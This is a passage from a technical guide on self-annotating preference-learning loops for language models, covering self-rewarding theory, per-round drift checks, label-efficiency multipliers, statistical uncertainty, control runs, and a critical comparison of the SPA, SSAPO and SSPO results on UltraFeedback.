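Lin's coding experiments can't settle the question for checkable tasks. Models trained on Python solved 17.8% of C++ problems after three stages and 16.0% after five, a difference within the margin of error. Lin doesn't report a C++ score for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, so we can't tell whether training made it worse at C++.

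### What the theory of repeated self-rewarding covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a more optimistic account, in which repeated rounds make a weak starting model matter less. The central quantity is the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_t^*(x)$ is the most likely answer under the model in round $t$. The condition number is 2 if the model gives its top answer a probability of 50% on every prompt, and 100 if that probability is 1%.

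A single update can fail because a model that spreads its probability thinly rarely samples its top answer, so the training data contain little evidence about it. The paper counts a prompt as a failure if the updated model gives its top answer a probability of at most 50%. For the hardest problems, no algorithm can push the share of failures below roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $|\Pi|$ the number of models that training could choose from. Halving this limit takes four times as many examples.

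The condition number $\kappa_0$ becomes very large for long answers. If the likeliest next token always has a probability of 90%, the likeliest 100-token answer has a probability of $0.9^{100}$, and $\kappa_0$ is about 38,000, which is more than the number of pairs in any round of SPA. At 300 tokens, $\kappa_0$ is about 50 trillion. Ordinary chat models are useful without giving any single long answer a probability of 50%, so failure in this sense is weak evidence about the quality of their answers.

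For repeated rounds, the paper derives

$$\kappa_T\le U+q^T(\kappa_0-U),\qquad q\approx\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

where $U$ is the value that the condition number settles towards and $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round. If $q=0.1$ and $U=10$, a starting value of 1,000 falls to at most 109, then 20, then 11. More examples per round make $q$ smaller, so the model needs fewer rounds.

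The final guarantee bounds the share of prompts on which the model gives its top answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. Only $B_T$ depends on $\kappa_0$, and it shrinks with every round.

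Including the starting model in the definition of $c$ weakens this conclusion. Since no top answer has a probability below $c$, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and $B_T$ can't exceed $A$. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. A weak start also lowers $c$, which raises $A$ permanently. Leaving the starting model out of $c$ would avoid the problem, but it would require assuming that the model becomes confident after the first round, which is much of what the theorem is meant to show.

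The assumptions also exclude the failures that loops have shown in practice. The theory assumes that training can reach the ideal model and that confidence and margin stay above zero throughout. The reward is the model's own log-probability, so a bias towards length, or any other disagreement with people, never counts as an error. The prompts all come from one distribution, so the result doesn't cover skills outside it. A loss of variety counts as success, because a model that gives the same answer every time has a condition number of 1, the best possible. The theorem can support the claim that a loop makes its model more decisive, but whoever runs the loop still has to check whether the model has improved.

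### What to check after each round

Five measurements track the changes described above. Most of them need the same prompts and sampling settings in every round, because otherwise a change in the test could look like a change in the model.

| Check | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Have the new model label the held-out human pairs | A fall larger than noise explains |
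| Flipped labels | Count the pairs on which the model's choice differs from the last round's | Many flips without better agreement |
| Wins by the longer answer | Compare the share in the model's labels with the share in people's labels | A widening gap between the two |
| Variety | Sample ten answers to each of 100 prompts and count the distinct ones | A steady fall |
| Off-target tasks | Run several hundred mathematics or coding problems with checkable answers | A fall larger than noise explains |

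A low flip rate shows only that the model's preferences are changing little, so the flip rate should be read alongside agreement with the human labels. If 12% of labels flip and agreement rises by four points, the new model corrected the labels on 8% of the pairs and introduced errors on 4%. If agreement doesn't change, it introduced as many errors as it corrected.

A model's preference for longer answers should be compared with people's. If people prefer the longer answer in 55% of pairs, a model that does so in 57% isn't obviously biased, but one that does so in 75% almost certainly is. An automatic similarity measure can group near-copies so that distinct answers can be counted. It should compare equal lengths of text, such as the first 100 words, because long answers can look similar just because they cover the same points.

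The same held-out human pairs can be reused every round without new labels, but they slowly become dated. If the seed-trained model wrote their answers, they may not resemble what the model writes three rounds later. Having people label a small batch of current answers shows whether agreement on the old pairs still reflects how well the model judges its current answers. Agreement measures only the model's labelling, so people have to compare its answers with the previous round's to find out whether they have improved.

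Yang and colleagues argue that self-improving systems need continuous automated evaluation because human evaluation doesn't scale. Automated checks work well for variety, label flips and checkable tasks, so they can run on every saved model. But an automatic judge that shares the model's bias would rate the drift favorably, and only human labels can show whether a flipped label is an improvement.

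### A stopping decision worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has run three rounds and measured the model after each one. People preferred the longer answer in 248 of the team's 450 held-out pairs.

| | After the seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, out of 450 pairs | 306 | 320 | 324 | 320 |
| Labels flipped since the last stage | – | 60 | 50 | 44 |
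| Model prefers the longer answer, out of 450 pairs | 256 | 270 | 298 | 334 |
| Distinct answers out of ten | 7.1 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Mathematics problems solved, out of 500 | 260 | 262 | 257 | 236 |

Before the first round, the team agreed to reject any round that broke at least two of these limits:

- Agreement falls by more than two standard errors from the last round.
- The model prefers the longer answer at least 15 percentage points more often than people do.
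- The number of distinct answers falls more than a quarter below the seed-trained model's, which means below 5.3.
- The mathematics score falls by more than two standard errors from the best earlier round.

Stopping only when two limits are broken makes it less likely that one noisy measurement ends the loop. The limits are judgment calls, and a team building a mathematics tutor might reject a round for breaking the last limit alone.

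The change in agreement is too small to justify rejecting round 3. Of the 44 flipped labels, the model corrected 20 and made 24 wrong, and the net loss of four pairs is smaller than its standard error of $\sqrt{44}\approx 6.6$ pairs. But 40 of the 44 flips favored the longer answer. The model now prefers the longer answer on 86 more pairs than people do, an excess of 19 points, which breaks the length limit. Variety, at 3.9, also breaks its limit.

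In mathematics, the model solves 18 problems that it failed after round 1 and fails 44 that it had solved. The net loss of 26, with a standard error of $\sqrt{62}\approx 7.9$, exceeds this limit too, so the team rejects round 3.

Round 2 stays within every limit, but its answers are less varied than round 1's, and its gain of four pairs in agreement doesn't show that it is better. The team therefore pays people to compare the two models' answers to 200 new prompts without knowing which model wrote which. This costs 67 cents per comparison, or about $134 in total. People prefer round 2's answer on 116 prompts, or 58%, which is 2.3 standard errors above an even split, so the team keeps round 2. If people had preferred it on close to 100 prompts, round 1 would have been the safer choice because its answers are more varied and it has a weaker preference for length.

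The team could also repeat round 3 starting from round 2's model, with a length penalty or with rejected answers from the initial model. Each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so the team should decide in advance how many to allow.

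## How to measure label efficiency

A self-annotation loop can improve a model without saving many labels. Measuring the savings requires comparing the loop's results with those achieved without it, using the same labels or more of them. There are four useful ways to make this comparison, and the same experiment can look much more impressive by one than by another.

### Four measures

Let $Q_{\text{loop}}(n)$ be the quality of the model that a loop produces from $n$ gold labels. Let $Q_{\text{base}}(n)$ be the quality of a baseline, usually the same starting model trained on the same $n$ labels without the loop. Quality can be any score that rises as the model improves, such as a win rate or accuracy on held-out pairs.

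The quality gain at equal labels is

$$G(n)=Q_{\text{loop}}(n)-Q_{\text{base}}(n)$$

It tells someone who already has $n$ labels whether a loop would get more out of them.

The label multiplier compares label counts at equal quality:

$$M(q)=\frac{n_{\text{base}}(q)}{n_{\text{loop}}(q)}$$

Here $n(q)$ is the smallest number of gold labels a method needs to reach quality $q$. This is the right measure for someone buying labels, because a multiplier of 5 means that an equally good model would need five times as many gold labels without the loop.

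The share of the gap recovered is

$$S(n)=\frac{Q_{\text{loop}}(n)-Q_{\text{base}}(n)}{Q_{\text{full}}-Q_{\text{base}}(n)}$$

where $Q_{\text{full}}$ is the quality under full annotation. It tells someone with a large unlabelled pool how much quality they give up by not labelling all of it.

Total cost is

$$C=pL+gH+F$$

where $p$ is the price of a label, $L$ the number of labels bought for any purpose, $g$ the price of a GPU hour, $H$ the GPU hours, including failed runs, and $F$ everything else, mostly engineers' time. It shows which way of reaching a required quality is cheapest.

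The Llama-3-8B experiment by He and colleagues gives the first three measures: a gain of 15.4 points at 43,750 gold labels, a multiplier a little over four, and 89% of the gap recovered. The 89% alone could mislead a reader into thinking the loop had replaced nearly all of the 700,000 labels.

Some papers report a saving, $1-1/M$, instead of the multiplier $M$. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, do this for regressions that combine a language model's labels with a limited number of human ones. They compare how many human labels a method would need if it kept only the model's top choice for each text with how many it would need if it kept the model's full set of probabilities. On news sentences that people had classed as fact, opinion or a mixture, keeping the probabilities saved 5.7% to 11.9% of human judgments, a multiplier of 1.06 to 1.14. Savings become hard to compare near 100%,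 where a small increase, such as from 90% to 95%, doubles the multiplier from 10 to 20.

The gap measure can also be applied to the labels themselves. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025, not the group behind ActiveDPO), a model labels a dataset, another model estimates which labels are wrong, and people correct as many as the budget allows. The measure is the share of the quality gap between machine and human labels that these corrections close, averaged over every budget from zero to the whole dataset. If quality means accuracy, reviewing labels at random scores 0.5, because checking 30% of labels corrects about 30% of the errors. Perfect targeting scores 0.9 if a fifth of the labels are wrong, so the useful range is much narrower than 0 to 1. The average also gives little weight to the small budgets that matter for a small seed, since all budgets under 10% together contribute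 at most 0.1.

### Working through SPA's seed sweep

Calculating a label-efficiency multiplier requires results at several label counts. Kim and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on seed label sets of four sizes. For each size, they trained once with DPO alone and once with two rounds of SPA. They used the same unlabelled prompts at every size, so only the seed set changed.

| Share of UltraFeedback labels | Approximate number | DPO, length-controlled | SPA, length-controlled | DPO, raw | SPA, raw |
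|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 500 | 7.85% | 10.36% | 5.53% | 11.34% |
| 1.7% | 1,000 | 7.68% | 12.36% | 5.49% | 13.72% |
| 3.3% | 2,000 | 9.03% | 16.23% | 7.68% | 19.94% |
| 10% | 6,000 | 11.37% | 18.52% | 9.32% | 23.79% |

The length-controlled gain at equal labels stops growing at about 2,000 labels.

For the multiplier, take the best DPO score, 11.37% with a tenth of the labels, and ask how many SPA needs to match it. The answer lies between 0.8%, where SPA scores 10.36%, and 1.7%, where it scores 12.36%. Doubling the labels tends to add a similar amount each time over a short range, so it makes sense to interpolate on a log scale:

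$$\log n^*=\log 0.8+\frac{11.37-10.36}{12.36-10.36}\,\big(\log 1.7-\log 0.8\big)$$

This gives $n^*\approx 1.2\%$, or about 700 labels, and a multiplier near 8.5. Wang and Li interpolate on an ordinary scale, which would give 8.0 here, so the choice of scale makes little difference when the neighbouring points are close together.

On the raw win rate, SPA with the smallest seed scores 11.34%, which is higher than DPO's best score of 9.32%. The multiplier is therefore above 12, but how far above is unknown because nobody tested a smaller seed. In such a case, reporting the lower bound is better than extrapolating the curve.

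A multiplier also depends on the quality at which one computes it, especially where the baseline has stopped improving. Kim and colleagues compare SPA with a version of Zephyr trained on all of UltraFeedback's labels, which scores 11.75%. That is only 0.38 points above DPO's 11.37%, with ten times as many labels. SPA needs about 1.35% of the labels to reach 11.75%, which makes the multiplier 74 instead of 8.5. A difference far smaller than the measurement error has raised the multiplier almost ninefold. A multiplier from the flat part of a baseline's curve therefore mostly reflects how flat the curve is. It is safer to compute it where the baseline is still clearly improving, and to give the whole curve so that others can choose a different point.

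The share of the gap has the opposite problem. With 2,000 labels and three rounds, SPA scores 15.39%, which gives

$$S=\frac{15.39-9.03}{11.75-9.03}\approx 2.3$$

The loop can recover 230% of what full annotation offers because full annotation isn't a ceiling here. SPA trains on its own new answers, while Zephyr trained on answers that came with the dataset.

The 8.5-fold reduction in labels looks financially worthwhile at human prices. At 67 cents each, 700 labels cost about $470 and 6,000 cost about $4,020. Two rounds of SPA cover 28,000 prompts and take 56 to 67 GPU hours at the speed Kim and colleagues report. At an assumed price of $1 per GPU hour, the loop saves roughly $3,500, though a week of an engineer's time could use up all of that. The computing costs less than the labels it replaces if each label costs more than about 1.3 cents, which human labels always will but labels from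 a strong model might not.

### Which measure of quality

The multipliers of 8.5 and over 12 come from the same models and differ only in whether the judge's score adjusts for length. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, studied this dependence on the metric directly, though for a different task and for the number of annotators per item instead of the number of items. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had judged every item, and Kohli trained on the answers of 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 of them to measure how much of the benefit of all 100 remained.

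| Annotators per item | Benefit recovered, matching people's spread of answers | Benefit recovered, finding the items people disagree on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Getting 90% of the benefit takes about 10 annotators when the measure is the match to people's answers, and more than 20 when the measure is finding the disputed items. Kohli explains that the match depends mostly on the share of the most common answer, which a few annotators estimate well. Finding the disputed items also depends on the minority answers, which take more annotators to measure.

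The number of preference labels needed may similarly depend on the measure of quality. A few hundred might be enough for a model to pick the right winner most of the time, but a confidence filter also needs accurate probabilities. Anyone reporting a multiplier should therefore choose the measure of quality before seeing the results, and also report the multiplier for each of the other measures.

### How certain a multiplier is

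Every score in the sweep has some error from the choice of test prompts. If each of the benchmark's 805 prompts counts as a plain win or loss, a 15% win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. This is an approximation, because the real judge gives graded preferences and the length adjustment uses a regression, but it is close enough to judge whether a one-point gap is meaningful. DPO's score drops slightly when the number of labels doubles from 500 to 1,000, which suggests this kind of noise.

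More test prompts would not remove the error from the choice of seed. The three seeds of 2,000 labels that Kim and colleagues drew show how large it is, with two rounds of SPA from each:

| | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, length-controlled | 9.03% | 8.74% | 9.54% |
| SPA, length-controlled | 16.23% | 13.77% | 16.38% |
| DPO, raw | 7.68% | 7.17% | 7.59% |
| SPA, raw | 19.94% | 20.06% | 19.74% |

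SPA's length-controlled scores average 15.46% over three runs, with a variance of 2.10. The standard 95% confidence interval for that mean is about 11.8% to 19.1%, which includes the strongest baseline's score of 11.98%. Kim and colleagues give a much narrower interval, with a lowest value of 13.36%, and note that this still exceeds the baseline. But 13.36 is the mean minus the variance, which isn't a valid confidence limit because variance is in squared points and can't be subtracted from a score.

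Comparing the methods seed by seed gives stronger evidence than that interval suggests. DPO and SPA started from the same three seeds, so the difference between their scores on each seed removes some of the variation due to which seed was drawn. SPA leads by 7.2, 5.0 and 6.8 points, an average of 6.4, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 9.2. SPA's advantage over training on the seed alone is therefore well supported for this model and benchmark, although its size is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

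The raw scores vary much less than the length-controlled scores, probably because seed B led to longer answers, which scored just as well before the length adjustment but lower after it.

These errors carry over to the multiplier. If chance had lowered all of SPA's scores by 1.45 points, the standard deviation between seeds, SPA would have needed 1.8% of the labels to match DPO at 10%, and the multiplier would be 5.4. If chance had raised the scores by the same amount, the smallest seed set would have been more than enough, and the multiplier would be over 12. The sweep therefore gives a multiplier of about 5 to more than 12, with a central estimate of 8.5.

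### Nested subsets and repeated draws

Two habits make such a curve more precise for little extra money. One is to nest the label sets. Shuffle the gold labels once, then use the first 500, the first 1,000, the first 2,000 and so on, so that each set contains the smaller ones. Any difference between two sizes then comes from the added labels, not from an unusually good or bad small sample. For a quantity that behaves like an average with variance $\sigma^2$ per label, the variance of the difference between a set of size $n$ and one of size $2n$ is

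$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1n-\frac1{2n}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}\ \text{if nested},\qquad \sigma^2\left(\frac1n+\frac1{2n}\right)=\frac{3\sigma^2}{2n}\ \text{if separate}$$

Nesting cuts it to a third. A trained model isn't an average of its labels, so the real benefit will differ, but nesting takes no extra work.

The other habit is to repeat the whole curve with new shuffles, giving the loop and the baseline the same labels each time. Wang and Li could run 2,000 paired draws because a regression takes little computing. Kohli trained 25 models for each number of annotators, with five random samples of annotators for each of five random starting points, which separates variation due to the labels from variation due to training. A preference loop takes more computing. Five shuffles of a four-point curve would take 20 runs of SPA, or about 1,200 GPU hours.

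A few extra draws can make the confidence interval much narrower. The paired differences in SPA's three draws have a standard deviation of 1.16 points, so the 95% interval extends 2.9 points to either side of the mean. With five draws and the same standard deviation, it would extend 1.4 points. The interval is so wide with three draws because three values give a poor estimate of their spread, and the interval has to allow for the possibility that the estimate is too low. If money is short, five draws at each of two well-chosen label counts are more useful than one draw at each of ten.

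It also helps to compute a separate multiplier from each draw and report all of them, because a multiplier computed from averaged curves hides the draws in which the two curves barely differ.

### Testing a claim to match full annotation

Papers often say that a loop "matches" full annotation because the difference between the two isn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because a small enough sample can make any difference insignificant. The claim needs a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a cheaper treatment isn't meaningfully worse than the standard one.

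1. Before the experiment, choose a margin $\delta$, the largest loss of quality that would be acceptable in exchange for the saved labels.
2. Measure the difference $\hat\Delta$ between the loop's model and the fully annotated one, with its standard error.
3. Accept the claim only if even a pessimistic reading of the result stays within the margin:

$$\hat\Delta-1.645\,\text{SE}>-\delta$$

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly accepting a model that is worse by $\delta$ to 5%.

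Suppose people compare the two models' answers directly, and the team would accept a loop whose answers win 45% of the time or more, a margin of five points below an even split. If the models are equally good, the test has an 80% chance of confirming it with

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 0.25}{0.05^2}\approx 620$$

comparisons, which cost about $415 at 67 cents each. A margin of three points takes about 1,720 comparisons and $1,150. With only 200 comparisons, a perfect tie would still be compatible with the loop winning just 44% of the time.

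The margin must also be small compared with the gain from full annotation over the seed alone. In the SPA experiments, full annotation scored 11.75% and the seed alone 9.03%, a gain of 2.7 points. With a margin of three points, training on the seed alone would count as matching full annotation, provided that the test was precise enough. A more sensible margin would be 0.7 points, which requires the loop to keep at least three quarters of the gain. The benchmark is far too small to test for that margin. If the two scores are treated as independent, each with a standard error of about 1.1 points, a tie would still be consistent with a loss of 2.6 points, nearly the whole gain. Using the same prompts for both models reduces the error somewhat, but hardly enough.

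Passing the test supports a claim only about the two models that people compared. A claim about the method requires a test on the differences from several seed draws. With few draws, the multiplier must be larger than 1.645 (2.13 for five draws).

### Controls

A gain over the seed-trained model can come from accurate pseudo-labels, but also from the loop's longer training, its additional prompts, or its use of answers the model itself wrote. Five comparison runs separate these causes.

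| Control | How to run it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | Train on the seed without a loop | The seed labels were enough by themselves |
| No seed | Run the loop with no gold labels | The starting model already had the preferences |
| Shuffled labels | Assign the pseudo-labels at random | Extra training helps whatever the labels are |
| Full annotation, off-policy | Train on gold labels for all the existing pairs | Buying labels the usual way would do better |
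| Gold labels, on-policy | Put gold labels on the loop's own pairs | Better labels on the same answers would do better |

The seed-only run is the baseline in every measure that compares the loop with ordinary training, so a weak seed-only run makes the loop look better than it is. It should get as much tuning as the loop, and one version should train for as many updates as the loop does, in case the loop's advantage comes only from longer training. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) reimplemented several methods for images and tuned the labels-only baseline as much as each method. The methods' advantage over the baseline was smaller than earlier papers had reported, because those papers had often compared a carefully tuned method with a neglected baseline.

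If a run without the gold seed labels does as well as the full loop, a label multiplier is meaningless, because the gold labels didn't improve the result. Both runs have to start from the same model. Kim and colleagues' run without seed labels started from a different model than their main SPA run, so one can't subtract its small gain from SPA's.

Two ways of shuffling labels are useful. Flipping a coin for every pseudo-label, much as Galatolo and Beloucif did, keeps the prompts, answers and amount of training but removes all information about which answer is better. Shuffling the seed labels and then running the loop normally tests whether the labeller learned anything from them. Lee and colleagues tested this by swapping half of their seed labels. Another useful variant marks the longer answer as preferred in every pair. If that works as well as the model's own labels, the loop has probably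 learned little besides a preference for longer answers.

Wang and Li ran the equivalent check for their method. They simulated data in which the model's full probabilities contained no information beyond its top choice. The advantage of keeping the probabilities disappeared completely, which makes their small savings believable.

### Gold labels on the loop's own answers

The two controls with many gold labels are easy to confuse. One is ordinary full annotation, which puts gold labels on answers that other models wrote, as in a public dataset. A loop like SPA differs from this control in both the labels and the answers, so it can outperform the control even with poor labels if its answers are more useful for training.

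As an invented example, suppose the seed alone scores 9%, the loop 15%, gold labels on off-policy pairs 12%, and gold labels on the loop's own pairs 18%. The loop gains 6 points over the seed. Ordinary full annotation, which uses the off-policy pairs, gains only 3, so by that comparison the loop recovers 200% of the gap. Gold labels on the loop's own pairs gain 9, so by that comparison it recovers 67%. With gold labels, switching from off-policy to on-policy answers raises the score by 6 points, while wrong pseudo-labels lower it by 3. Without the last control, pseudo-labels would look better than gold ones.

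This control becomes ambiguous after the first round. A model trained on gold labels generates different answers from one trained on pseudo-labels, so by the second round the two runs have different pairs to label. Researchers can put gold labels on the pairs from the original loop, which isolates the effect of label quality, or let the model trained on gold labels generate its own answers, which compares two complete procedures. Either is informative as long as they report which one they used.

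Most people skip this control because of its cost. Human labels for SPA's 58,000 pairs would cost almost $39,000. Labeling only the 8,000 pairs of the first round, where the comparison is also cleanest, would cost about $5,400. If the gold labels come from a strong model instead, the control is cheap and there is little reason to leave it out.

### What counts as a label

Published counts often cover only the seed. Adding equal numbers of checking and test labels to both sides brings the multiplier closer to one. Take the 450 checking labels and 550 test labels from the budget of 3,000 described earlier, and apply them to the SPA sweep:

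| Labels included | Baseline | Loop | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 6,000 | 700 | 8.5 |
| Training and checking | 6,450 | 1,150 | 5.6 |
| Training, checking and testing | 7,000 | 1,700 | 4.1 |

Research papers can reasonably leave test labels out of the count, because those only measure the method, whereas labels for tuning and checking help produce the model. A self-annotation loop usually needs more tuning and checking labels than plain DPO because it has more settings, such as the number of rounds, the confidence threshold and any length penalty. Kim and colleagues changed the learning rate for Phi-2, and both the learning rate and $\beta$ for Llama-3 and Phi-3. A team with a new model would have to find its own values.

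Experiments on learning from few labels often use far more validation labels than that setting would allow. Oliver and colleagues point out that a common image test used 1,000 labels for training and about 7,000 for validation, although anyone with 8,000 labels would train on most of them. In Kohli's recent experiment with three annotators per training item, the 2,179 training items account for about 6,500 judgments. The 467 validation items, which Kohli used to choose when to stop training, keep all 100 annotators each, for 46,700 judgments. Kohli says that a pipeline whose validation budget is also limited may gain less.

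Labels used for tuning can help more than extra training labels, though. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) train reward models on mixed data, learning how much to weight each pair so as to lower the loss on a small target set of high-quality pairs. They compared three uses of a fixed number of science, mathematics and coding pairs: training on all of them, using all of them as the target, and using 250 as the target and training on the rest. The split had the lowest loss on held-out pairs for every total they tested. The comparison is fair because the target pairs count toward the same total as the training pairs.

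The target set becomes a kind of training data. In one run by Driss and colleagues, the first few weight adjustments improved the held-out loss, but later ones fitted the target set too closely. The researchers therefore kept separate test pairs, and another 100 pairs for choosing when to stop.

Three smaller rules prevent most disputes over counting:

- Count judgments, not pairs. If three people label each of 1,000 pairs, that is 3,000 labels. Wang and Li count 100 sentences with five judgments each as 500.
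- Count a label once, even if the loop trains on it in every round.
- Include labels that the team bought and then discarded, such as ties or a bad first batch.

### Labels inside borrowed models

A loop that uses a third-party reward model also relies on the labels that trained that model. PairRM was trained on about 500,000 pairs, including 179,000 on summaries, 161,000 from HH-RLHF and some from UltraFeedback, so it may have seen the gold labels that the experiment was hiding. Although the PairRM loop nominally starts from 2,000 seed labels, its result is weak evidence of what 2,000 labels can do.

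Whether to count such labels depends on what the count is for. A company that can download PairRM for free can leave out its 500,000 labels and count only the new ones it has to buy. To support a claim that a few labels are enough to teach a preference, all 500,000 should be included. The two counts rank methods the same way only if the self-annotation method and the baseline have access to the same borrowed models, so the baseline should be allowed to use PairRM too, for instance to label extra pairs once without iterating. An instruction-tuned starting model may also have been trained on its developer's preference labels. Those are harder to count, but both methods benefit from them if they start from the same model.

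A general-purpose model also brings in borrowed knowledge when it supplies labels directly. Such a label has some value, but it shouldn't be counted as equal to a person's. Driss and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label 155,577 pairs on which users of the Arena website had voted. Its choices matched the users' 68% of the time. They then trained reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels, and on both together. With every pair weighted equally, the model trained on human labels alone did best on held-out expert votes.

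The rule for random errors roughly predicts this. If the votes are the standard, a label that matches them 68% of the time is worth about 0.13 of a vote, so 110,000 of them are worth about 14,000. In an equally weighted mixture, the average label carries 55% of the signal of a vote, and the whole set is worth

$$155{,}000\times 0.55^2\approx 46{,}000$$

votes, almost the same as the 45,000 human ones alone. The ideal weights would raise that to about 59,000. When Driss and colleagues learned the weights, the mixture did become the best of the three, although learning them took a target set of 3,000 further expert votes.

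The 68% measures how often Gemini matches a single user's vote, which is a noisy record of what most people prefer, so it isn't Gemini's accuracy. Suppose a user agrees with the majority 80% of the time and Gemini's errors are independent of the user's. A 68% match rate then implies that Gemini also agrees with the majority about 80% of the time. If so, 110,000 Gemini labels should have beaten 45,000 votes. They did much worse, so either Gemini is less accurate than this estimate or, perhaps more likely, its errors follow a pattern that more labels can't average out. Collecting several votes on each of a few hundred of the same pairs would help to distinguish these explanations, and would give a team a much better idea of how useful the model's labels are before it replaces thousands of human ones.

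## What the published savings show

Three of the methods described earlier have reported label savings on UltraFeedback. Kim and colleagues report that SPA with 3.3% of the labels beats ordinary training on all of them. Chu and colleagues report a much higher score for SSAPO with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues report that SSPO, presented at ICLR 2026, beats strong baselines trained on 10% of the labels while using only 1%. All three evaluations rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, the 805-prompt benchmark used for most of the win rates quoted so far. The table shows their main results on Mistral-7B.

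| | SPA | SSAPO | SSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 2,000 | 2,000 | 611 |
| Who gave them | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Other training data | 58,000 prompts | 58,000 prompts | 20,786 prompts with one answer each |
| Starting model | Mistral-7B-v0.1, tuned on UltraChat conversations | Same as SPA | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
| Baseline for the claim | DPO on all the labels | SPA's published score | Six methods with 6,113 labels |
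| Best baseline score | 11.75% | 15.39% | 19.1% |
| Method's score | 15.39% | 24.44% | 26.7% |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |

### Whose labels the methods save

GPT-4 produced all of these labels by rating the answers in UltraFeedback, although all three papers describe the labels as human. The experiments therefore measure how many fewer GPT-4 labels a method needs.

Lee and colleagues justify their work by the price of expert judgments, which they put at $10 to $30 each. At that price, the 5,502 extra labels needed to go from 1% to 10% of UltraFeedback would cost about $55,000 to $165,000. If labels from a strong model are assumed to cost one cent each, the same number would cost about $55. The larger saving depends on the result also holding for expert labels, which none of the three papers tests.

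Human labels would probably contain more random errors. If a fifth of them were wrong at random, 2,000 would carry about as much information as 720 error-free labels. In the seed sweep by Kim and colleagues, 720 labels correspond to scores of about 11.4% for SPA and 7.8% for plain DPO, so the loop's gain would be about half what it was with 2,000. The label multiplier wouldn't necessarily fall, because random errors increase the number of labels both methods need.

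Preferences shared by the labeler and the judge are harder to correct for. GPT-4 provided the labels, wrote the answers that the trained models compete against, and judged the results. If it favors numbered lists, for example, a model that learns to write them gets a higher score whether or not people like them. The starting model for SPA had also been trained to imitate UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated with OpenAI's ChatGPT. It may have shared many of GPT-4's preferences before it was trained on any preference labels, in which case the seed labels only had to strengthen them. An expert's preferences could differ much more from the model's and could take more labels to teach.

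### SPA with 3.3% of the labels

SPA's 15.39% is higher than the 11.75% from full annotation, but full annotation was easy to beat because DPO barely improved after the first tenth of the labels.

The baseline doesn't seem unusually weak for its kind. Kim and colleagues trained their own copy of Zephyr, with the same starting model and the same cleaned version of UltraFeedback as SPA. Chen and colleagues tested the public Zephyr for their work on DICE and measured 12.69%, about a point higher. Still, the baseline is only one way of using 60,000 labels, and with a better one the model might have kept improving beyond the first 6,000.

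The two models also trained on different answers. The comparison lacks a control run that trains on SPA's own pairs with gold labels. GPT-4 could have supplied all 58,000 labels for about $580, at one cent each.

The closest available comparison is the loop that used PairRM to label the model's own answers. After three rounds it scored 11.87%, almost the same as full annotation. Training on the model's own answers was therefore not enough by itself to produce SPA's score. But PairRM may be a worse labeller than GPT-4, so we can't tell from this whether SPA's pseudo-labels are better or worse than gold labels would have been on the same answers.

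The lead looks smaller on other measures. On MT-Bench, SPA scored 6.94 and the fully annotated model scored 6.87. The benchmark has 80 two-part questions, so each average comes from 160 grades. If grades typically vary by two points, each average has a standard error of about 0.16, more than twice the difference. SPA's answers were also much longer. They averaged 2,749 characters after two rounds, compared with 1,552 for the fully annotated model. The length-controlled rate adjusts for this statistically, but a reader who wants short answers would still get long ones.

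The experiment supports the narrower claim that, for this starting model, 2,000 labels and a self-annotation loop did better on GPT-4's benchmark than 60,000 labels and one ordinary DPO run.

### A second group runs SPA

Lee and colleagues ran SPA themselves as a baseline for SSPO. They also tested SSRM and KTO, a method that learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. The table gives length-controlled win rates with 611 and 6,113 gold labels.

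| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct, 611 | Mistral-7B-Instruct, 6,113 | Llama-3-8B, 611 | Llama-3-8B, 6,113 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| KTO | 16.4% | 18.8% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| SSRM | 14.9% | 16.2% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| SPA | 18.2% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 20.7% |

With 611 labels, SPA led DPO by 1.2 points on Mistral and 1.3 on Llama-3. In the original experiments on Mistral, it led by an average of 6.4 points over three seed sets. Several changes could explain the smaller gain:

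- The seed was less than a third of the size. In the original sweep, the gain was 2.5 points with about 500 labels and 4.7 with about 1,000, so 611 labels should give roughly 3.
- The starting model was stronger. DPO alone brought it to 17.0%, compared with 9.03% in the original experiment.
- The learning rate was 20 times as high and $\beta$ was 0.01 instead of 0.1. Kim and colleagues had used these values for Llama-3 and Phi-3, but not for Mistral.
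- Training changed only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA, which limits how the model can adapt.

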